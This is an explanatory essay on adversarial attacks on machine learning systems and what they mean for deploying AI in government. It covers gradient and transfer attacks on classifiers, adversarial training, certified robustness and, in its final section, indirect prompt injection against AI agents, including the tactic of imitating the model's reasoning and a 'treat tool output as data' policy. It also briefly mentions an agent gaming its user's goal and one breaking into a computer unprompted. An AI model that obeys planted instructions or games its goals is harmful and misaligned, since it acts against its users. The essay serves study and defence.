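# Adversarial attacks on machine learning systems as a barrier to deploying AI in government and other high-stakes settings

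## What is an adversarial attack on a machine learning system?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine learning system fail. The attacker chooses an input, or tampers with the data the system learns from, so that the system makes a wrong prediction or acts against its user. For example, an attacker can alter the pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign, or plant a sentence in an email that makes an automated assistant send private files to a stranger. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

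Officials have begun to ask openly whether adversarial attacks should keep AI out of public services, hospitals or power grids. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how far security weaknesses hold back wider use of AI agents. Whether attacks should rule out using AI depends on the kind of system and on who might attack it, so it helps to begin with what these systems compute.

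### Classifiers, language models and agents

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A typical image classifier multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through further layers of similar arithmetic to produce a score for each category. It predicts the category with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the scores match the labels as often as possible. The resulting rule fits the examples statistically, but nothing in the procedure makes it rely on the features a person would use, such as the shape of a stop sign.

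A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the pick is usually partly random, the same prompt can give different answers. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the user supplies all reach the model in the same sequence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST publishes as voluntary guidance, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

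An agent adds the ability to act. CAISI defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The model produces text that names a tool and what to do with it. The scaffolding then runs the tool, for example to send an email, open a web page or execute a command, and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there. A classifier's error is a wrong label that a person or another machine still has to act on, while an agent's error may already be an action.

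### Accidental and adversarial error

All learned systems make mistakes, and developers usually measure how often by testing the system on a random sample of inputs. For example, a classifier that checks scanned identity documents and is right on 99% of random inputs will misjudge about 100 of every 10,000 scans. These errors are scattered among people who did nothing to cause them. An office can plan for such errors, for instance by setting up an appeals desk.

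An attacker who wants a forgery accepted needs only one forged document that falls in the remaining 1%. They can submit it repeatedly or sell copies, and because a trained classifier normally computes the same output from the same input, it will be wrong every time. For this attacker the error rate is 100%. The 99% figure is still true, but only for inputs that arrive at random.

Ordinary testing can miss failures that an attacker would find, even when the number of tests is very large. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Instead of trying random inputs, an attacker searches for failures, for example by calculating which small changes to an input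 raise the score of a wrong category.

The difference also shows in how one adds up errors. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, sets two measures side by side. Let K be a set of k ways of altering an input, and let ℓ be the error on an input x with true label y after alteration T. Then

- average error = E[(1/k) Σ ℓ(T(x), y)], summed over all T in K
- worst-case error = E[max ℓ(T(x), y)], taken over all T in K

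where E means the average over ordinary inputs. If a classifier withstands four kinds of alteration perfectly and always fails on a fifth, its average error is 20% and its worst-case error is 100%. The paper favours worst-case measures for security-critical uses, on the ground that an attacker would probably go on exploiting whatever works. That seems right wherever someone gains from the failure. Where nobody does, the average is often the better guide, and a worst-case figure can make a perfectly usable system look hopeless.

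### Threat models

Calling a system secure means little without specifying which attackers it is secure against. A threat model specifies this by describing the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Integrity attacks get the attacker's item past a system that otherwise works normally. Availability attacks make the system useless to its legitimate users, and privacy attacks extract information. Goals also differ in how specific they are. Making a classifier mistake a stop sign for anything else is never harder than making it report one particular wrong sign. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, which means getting a model to produce what its owner has tried to prevent.

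An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from white-box, where they can read its parameters, to black-box, where they can only send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. For example, anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. Attackers also differ in what they can access, regardless of what they know. Some can write to the training data, some can edit a web page that an agent will later read, and many can only submit queries like any other user.

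An attacker's budget covers money, computing time, the number of tries and how far the attacker can change an input. For example, a malware author can rewrite a program to evade a detector, but the program must still do its damage.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of a system to assume an attacker has. Most tests of defences assume white-box access, since it permits the strongest attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) supports this practice because a defence that relies on secrecy puts the whole system at risk once the secret is out. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that, for a filter against prohibited images, it may be unrealistic to assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training set, but still advises designers to assume that they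 can keep very little secret. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* observes that protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders requires a different test from finding the worst that a self-driving car's vision can do. For a public body, the right assumption may depend on which model it procures, since attackers have white-box access to any model whose parameters anyone can download.

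### The main kinds of attack

The oldest kind of attack alters the input to a trained model. An image or file changed in this way is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. Besides the stop signs, Vassilev and colleagues cite glasses that caused a recognition system to misidentify the people wearing them in high-security settings.

Language models introduced attacks written in ordinary text. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection makes the model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in an email, document or web page for an agent to read, without interacting with the model directly. The assistant then acts against its own user, who may have done nothing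 unusual.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or alters training data so that the finished model misbehaves, either generally or only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger is called a backdoor. Poisoning requires some influence over the training process, which is usually hard to get. But Gmail's spam filter kept learning from new mail, and Vassilev and colleagues describe large-scale efforts around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt its classifier.

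Finally, attackers can steal information by querying a model. They may work out whether a given patient's record was in its training data, recover parts of that data, or build a working copy of the model. The discussion below does not cover theft, which matters here only because an attacker who has copied a model can study the copy with white-box access and then attack the original.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

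Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share that achieve the attacker's goal. This number depends heavily on what counts as an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios. Excluding duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, an ASR of about 3.2%. But participants asked for a formal judgement on only 67,634 of those attempts, presumably the ones they thought promising. As a share of that smaller number, the same successes give an ASR of 12.8%.

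By the larger count, every model failed at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The threat model favored attackers, because participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as the frequency of attacks in real use. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states more generally that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or attacker goals.

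A rate of half a percent sounds reassuring. It is much less so if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance of at least one success first exceeds 50% on the 139th attempt if the rate is 0.5%, and on the eighth if it is 8.5%. This is why evaluators also report measures such as ASR@10, which counts a case as a success if any of ten attempts works.

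Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes an experiment, first published in January 2025, in which staff used planted text to give five malicious tasks to an agent running on a 2024 model. The average success rate was 57% on single attempts and 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The most likely explanation is that the attacks worked readily for some tasks and hardly ever for others, however often the testers repeated them. An average over many attacks therefore gives misleading results in the formula, and an attacker whose method keeps failing may do better to change it than to repeat it. In the competition, where people did change their methods, successes grew roughly in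 proportion to attempts, with no sign during the contest that attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit.

Whoever runs a system can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. A bank, for example, can lock an account after several suspicious requests. Limiting attempts is far harder when an attacker sends the same email containing malicious instructions to ten thousand AI agents and needs only one to follow them.

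### From spam filters to agents

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a simple classifier and leave the message readable. In practice, spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, and when filters gained software to read it, they added visual noise to defeat the software. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning is suitable for adversarial settings, and sorted attacks by whether they occur during training or afterwards. The field gained wide attention only after Szegedy and colleagues first circulated a paper at the end of 2013 showing that changes invisible to the eye could make deep neural networks misidentify objects in images. Many later papers treat that result as the start of the field, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.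 With language models, attacks moved into plain text. Dziemian and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and Greshake and colleagues in 2023 with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection. By November 2026 attention had shifted to agents, and NIST (2026) released a draft revision of its taxonomy that focuses on them.

### Attacked, mistaken or acting unprompted

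Suppose an office agent marks an urgent message about a contract deadline as read, and its user misses the deadline. An attacker may have planted an instruction to do this in another email, a scenario that Dziemian and colleagues use to illustrate their competition. Or the agent may have misclassified the message as advertising. Or its user may have told it to keep the count of unread mail at zero, and it followed that instruction literally by marking everything as read, which researchers call specification gaming.

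The damage is identical, but only the planted instruction makes it an adversarial attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their taxonomy for this reason, and CAISI separates attacks and deliberately placed backdoors from the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten security. The cases can be difficult to tell apart afterwards. In most of its scenarios, the competition counted an attack as a success only if the agent's final reply concealed it. The evidence of such an attack is in tool logs that Dziemian and colleagues consider too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. An agent that breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to is a serious security failure and a reason for caution about deploying agents, but it is not evidence of how well agents withstand an outsider trying to subvert them.

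## How is an input computed that makes a classifier wrong, and how far can training prevent it?

An attacker can compute adversarial examples using the same mathematics that developers use to train a classifier. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is near zero when the probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Developers adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it.

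Let f be the classifier, x an ordinary input, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change to the input. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε prevents an attacker from replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, in which case the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers mostly measure the size of the change, ‖δ‖, in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker can alter every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

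### Following the gradient

An attacker cannot try every permitted change to an image, because there are too many. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, have 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Even an attacker who only raised or lowered each value by a fixed amount would have 2³⁰⁷² combinations to try.

The gradient offers a shortcut. It lists, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can produce the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack called the fast gradient sign method:

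x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Each input value goes up by ε where the gradient is positive and down by ε where it is negative. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that year, then labelled it a gibbon, according to a caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

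The method works on whole test sets as well as single pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered by this amount, but a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of them. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a more complex network made errors on about 87% of images and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. The common safeguard of sending a case to a human reviewer when the classifier's top probability is low would have missed most of these errors.

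A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 input values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and an attacker can raise or lower each value by 0.01. Each change then moves the score up or down by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the attacker picks directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, all the changes add up, and the score moves by 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.0.

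The chosen change is √10,000, or 100, times as effective as the random one. This factor grows with the number of input values, so a classifier of large images can handle visible random noise well and still fail on an attacker's invisible change. For the same reason, training on random noise gives little protection against an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack, it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

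Deep networks are not linear, and a single large step can overshoot where the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied how reliably PGD finds the worst permitted change. For individual images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended in many different places but reached very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better, though they accept that some isolated, much worse change could exist that PGD does not find.

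Attacks of this kind almost always succeed against a classifier with no defence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### Attacks without access to the parameters

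Computing a gradient by backpropagation requires white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can estimate the gradient by querying the system. If the system returns scores, the attacker can raise one input value slightly, see how the scores change, and repeat this for every other value. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single step would take over 150,000 queries. Practical query attacks therefore change many values at once. For example, Square Attack alters randomly placed square patches of an image and keeps an alteration only if it brings the scores closer to an error. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists Square Attack as one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a package that researchers use as a standard test of image classifiers.

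A system's owner can count and limit the queries made in a query attack, but a transfer attack needs hardly any. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute for the target model, uses white-box access to the substitute to compute adversarial examples, and submits only the finished images to the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes on the same altered images. It is the simplest way to use one AI system against another.

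An attack computed on a substitute network works better the more closely the substitute resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks and that labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD run on the network itself lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. Changes computed on an independently trained copy with the same design and training method lowered it to 64.2%, and changes computed on a copy trained in the ordinary way lowered it only to 86.0%.

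So the close substitute achieved more than half the effect of full access, and the poor one almost none. Keeping a model's parameters secret gives a public body real protection if outsiders cannot build a similar model. Secrecy probably protects it much less if it has lightly adapted a model that anyone can download, because attackers can use the original as an excellent substitute.

### Why such inputs exist

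Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Developers choose network components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, so the arithmetic of the 10,000 small changes applies approximately to deep networks too. This explanation corrected the earlier guess that deep networks fail because they are too complicated, but it does not explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people cannot see.

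Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that these patterns carry real information about the category. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and with each feature scaled to an average of zero,

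- a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, which means that it is correlated with the correct label
- it is robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all permitted changes δ, which means that it stays correlated even after the attacker's worst change.

A feature is called non-robust if it helps a classifier predict the right label but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will rely on any useful feature, robust or not. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust ones with a change that nobody notices.

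The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether non-robust features are informative on their own. They assigned each CIFAR-10 training image a wrong category according to a fixed rule, for instance that every dog becomes a cat. They altered each image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier gave that wrong category, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat". They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 43.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. When they chose the wrong categories at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data.

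The fixed-rule version is more convincing, even though its score is lower. Gabriel Goh showed that with random categories, traces of visible features can leak into the altered images and explain a little of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, every visible feature is associated with the wrong category, so the classifier can only have learned to recognize a cat from patterns that people cannot see. In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant model used. A classifier given ordinary training on these images became considerably more resistant to attack.

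This account also explains transfer, since two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues supported this by finding that network designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also more vulnerable to attacks computed on the original classifier.

They do not claim to explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful features.

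*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can alter several at once to produce a large effect on another. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness also changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness reduces superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can also arise without it.

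The two accounts may describe the same process. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to pack into the same space, so they overlap less. On an artificial dataset with known non-robust features, the network dropped exactly those.

Salvatore and colleagues study the geometry of the set of all images that a network labels, say, "cat" with a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability is high enough. The results often still look like noise to a person. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one category vary in only about 10 to 20. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost every image,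 so an attacker needs to make only a small change. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, but even the most robust networks labeled vastly more images as cats than any person would.

This is a correlation, and it does not show developers how to shrink the set. Gorton and Lewis write that researchers have not agreed on the basic mechanism. The account by Ilyas and colleagues has the clearest practical consequence for someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier. If the fragile patterns do help classify ordinary images, more data and better accuracy will not by themselves remove the weakness, and training that removes it will probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

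### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to attack the model while training it. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimum is the developer's, who looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change. In practice, the training software runs an attack on each batch of images, updates the weights using the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch.

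How much adversarial training helps depends on the attack used in it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier against the fast gradient sign method. Its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its accuracy on unaltered digits improved slightly. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted change is large, networks trained this way adapt to the narrow range of images that this one-step attack produces and have no resistance to PGD.

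Mądry and colleagues therefore trained against PGD itself. Their CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate under 20 steps of PGD with changes of up to 8/255. On unaltered images it was 87.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Small networks could not learn to classify the attacked images and gave every image the same label.

A defence can overfit to one attack, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) points out, so researchers now test with several. AutoAttack runs four attacks and has no settings for the tester to adjust. AutoAttack's developers used it to re-examine more than 50 published defences and found that many were more than ten percentage points less robust than reported, according to *Auto-ART*. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

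*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack with changes of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the most robust model correctly classifies 78.80% of unaltered images and 62.12% under attack, even though changes are limited to 4/255. So even the best models fail on roughly a quarter to two fifths of images when an attacker can make changes that are hard to see. Salvatore and colleagues note that figures like these are upper bounds, because an undiscovered, stronger attack could only lower them.

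The averages over each ranking are much lower than the top scores:

| Images | Permitted change | Models | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Difference from a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
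| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The last column gives the drop in ordinary accuracy. Bunzel matched each robust model to an ordinary one of the same architecture, or of a related architecture in about half the cases. He also compares the robust models with the best ordinary classifier on record, which makes the average drop on ImageNet 17.88 points. But the best ordinary classifiers often use different architectures and enormous amounts of extra data, so the matched figure is a better estimate of the drop caused by adversarial training itself. CIFAR-100 has photographs as small as those in CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 categories instead of ten, and under the same limit the drop is more than twice as large. This is worrying for real uses, which often involve many similar categories.

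It is unclear whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues give a simple mathematical example in which robust training must sacrifice accuracy, and another in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Some methods reduce the loss of accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested with changes of up to 8/255, the one closest to the best ordinary classifier, 4.27 points behind it, combines a robust and an ordinary classifier. *MeanSparse* (2024), the method behind the top CIFAR-10 entry, modifies a network after adversarial training so that small variations around the average value of each internal feature have no effect. This raises robustness with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Still, of the 184 models that Bunzel could match with ordinary counterparts, only two do better than those counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

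Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an office can choose between the most robust CIFAR-10 model and an ordinary one that is right on 99.5% of unaltered images and wrong on every attacked one. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than about 7% of all inputs are attacks. Few public services are likely to face attacks at that rate. Robust training is therefore usually justified only if errors caused by attacks do far more damage than ordinary ones, as they might when someone uses a forged document to open a bank account.

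### The cost in computation

Adversarial training also needs far more computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that attacking each batch with ten steps of PGD multiplies the computation in a training step by nine. Robust models also need much more data. The paper's best model was trained on 300 million artificial images resembling those in CIFAR-10, which has only 60,000 real images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record.

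To find out whether more computing power would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful processors then available. This extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but it suggests that scaling up current methods is unlikely to close the gap.

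Part of the gap comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that fooled their best model, and estimate that human accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 90%. The attack had changed about one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Their study was small, but if the estimate is right, the best CIFAR-10 model, at about 75%, is about 15 points below the highest accuracy it could realistically reach.

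Progress has been slow recently. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8% in 2017, measured with an easier test. It had reached about 71% before the work by Bartoldson and colleagues, and it rose to 74% and 75.28% in 2024. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison date from 2024. Researchers may have run out of ideas or moved on to language models. Either way, a buyer cannot assume that the problem will soon disappear.

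### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a network that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness aims to provide a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain such a proof for any classifier, including networks that were too large for other methods at the time.

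Cohen and colleagues use the term "smoothed classifier" for a procedure that adds different random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. An attacker who changes the original input slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much.

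To turn this into a guarantee, suppose the classifier puts a share p_A of the noisy copies into the leading category A, and the attacker then changes the image by δ. The proof uses only the classifier's votes, so it has to allow for the largest possible fall in A's share. Cohen and colleagues show that the share falls most when the classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

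In that case only distances along the attacker's direction matter, and along any one direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. If a share p_A of the copies falls on A's side, the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The attacker's change uses up a distance of ‖δ‖, measured in the ℓ2 norm. After it, A's share is therefore at least

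Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The same argument applies to the runner-up, whose share p_B can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Category A keeps its lead as long as the lower bound on its share exceeds the upper bound on the runner-up's. The two become equal when ‖δ‖ reaches

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If a change to the input has an ℓ2 norm below the certified radius R, it cannot alter the smoothed classifier's prediction, whatever method the attacker used to find the change.

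Suppose σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier puts 99% of noisy copies into the leading category and 1% into the runner-up. Then the radius R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If an attacker spreads a change of this size evenly over a colour image of 224×224 pixels, each of its 150,528 values changes by 1.16/√150,528, which is about 0.003, or roughly three quarters of a grey level. The attacker can also concentrate the change in fewer pixels. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change of size 1.0 could alter ten pixels by 80 grey levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

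On ImageNet, they obtained these results:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Images both correct and certified | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each row uses the noise level that works best for that radius. More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise, so accuracy again trades off against robustness. Researchers have since raised these percentages with better underlying classifiers, but they cannot improve the formula, because Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from the votes alone.

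These radii are small even compared with the changes allowed in the RobustBench tests. An attacker who changes every value of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255, the limit for ImageNet, makes a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, more than twice the largest radius in the table. The certificates and the leaderboard scores therefore measure different things, and a high score on one cannot substitute for a high score on the other.

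The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network and the software must estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture on a graphics card of the time, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and with 100 of them it took 0.15 seconds. But the classifier abstains when the vote is too close, and with 100 copies it abstained on 12% of ordinary images. An attacker can cause abstentions by choosing a change that brings the vote near a tie. In a border control system, for example, this would be an availability attack that sends every traveller to a human officer.

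### What a guarantee about small changes leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the prediction will stay the same near one image, but not that the prediction is correct. If the classifier mistakes a genuine passport for a forgery, that wrong prediction can still have a certificate with a large radius. Because each certificate covers a single image, a developer cannot prove before deployment that the images the classifier will receive in use will have certificates.

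Protection can also end abruptly at the limit chosen for training. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that value. Attackers can exceed a limit that researchers picked for convenience.

Many useful attacks make large changes by this measure. Rotating a photograph slightly changes almost every pixel, often by far more than 8/255, though the rotation would barely matter to a person. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely. A forger needs only a document that the system, and perhaps a busy clerk, will accept, even if it doesn't closely resemble a genuine original.

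Robustness to small changes is still worth measuring. A classifier that fails when every pixel shifts by an invisible amount has clearly not learned its categories the way people have, and attackers who can make larger changes will fool it even more easily. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the test covers only one family of attacks. For a use such as checking identity documents, where attackers have a motive and control what they submit, neither a RobustBench score nor a certified radius would justify relying on the classifier alone.

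For language models, even defining a small change is hard. Adding "not" to a sentence changes very little text but reverses its meaning, so a guarantee that the output stays the same would be undesirable. An instruction planted in an email may be a whole paragraph that anyone could read, and no choice of ε separates it from the legitimate text around it.

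## How can text in a document or web page take over an AI agent?

An instruction written as an ordinary sentence in an email can take over an agent. The model receives the email in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the user's request, and it has no step that verifies who wrote each part.

Developers put markers into the token sequence to show where the user's message begins or a tool's output ends, and they train models to obey the developer and the user rather than a document. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes a model less likely to obey a document. A model trained on many examples of planted instructions will usually ignore a new one, but an attacker can search for wording unlike any of the examples. And because the software picks tokens partly at random, an instruction that fails nine times may work on the tenth.

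Attackers exploit the shared sequence by imitating the model's own reasoning, so that the agent might continue from a conclusion the attacker has written. Dziemian and colleagues found that this was the most successful strategy in the competition with 464 participants. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% of attempts overall.

For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection measured how much a written warning helps. Staff gave ordinary tasks to agents built on 11 models and planted a message in the output of a tool, for example in the body of an email. The message was written as if it came from the user, and it asked the agent to do something for the attacker first. In one set of 949 trials per model, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. Staff then added a short policy to the developer's instructions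 that told the agent to treat tool output as data and never as new orders. The rate fell to 1.1% for Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B.

That is a large improvement for a few sentences of text. But the policy is only more text in the same sequence, and Reflection tried a single message that was not adapted to the policy.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

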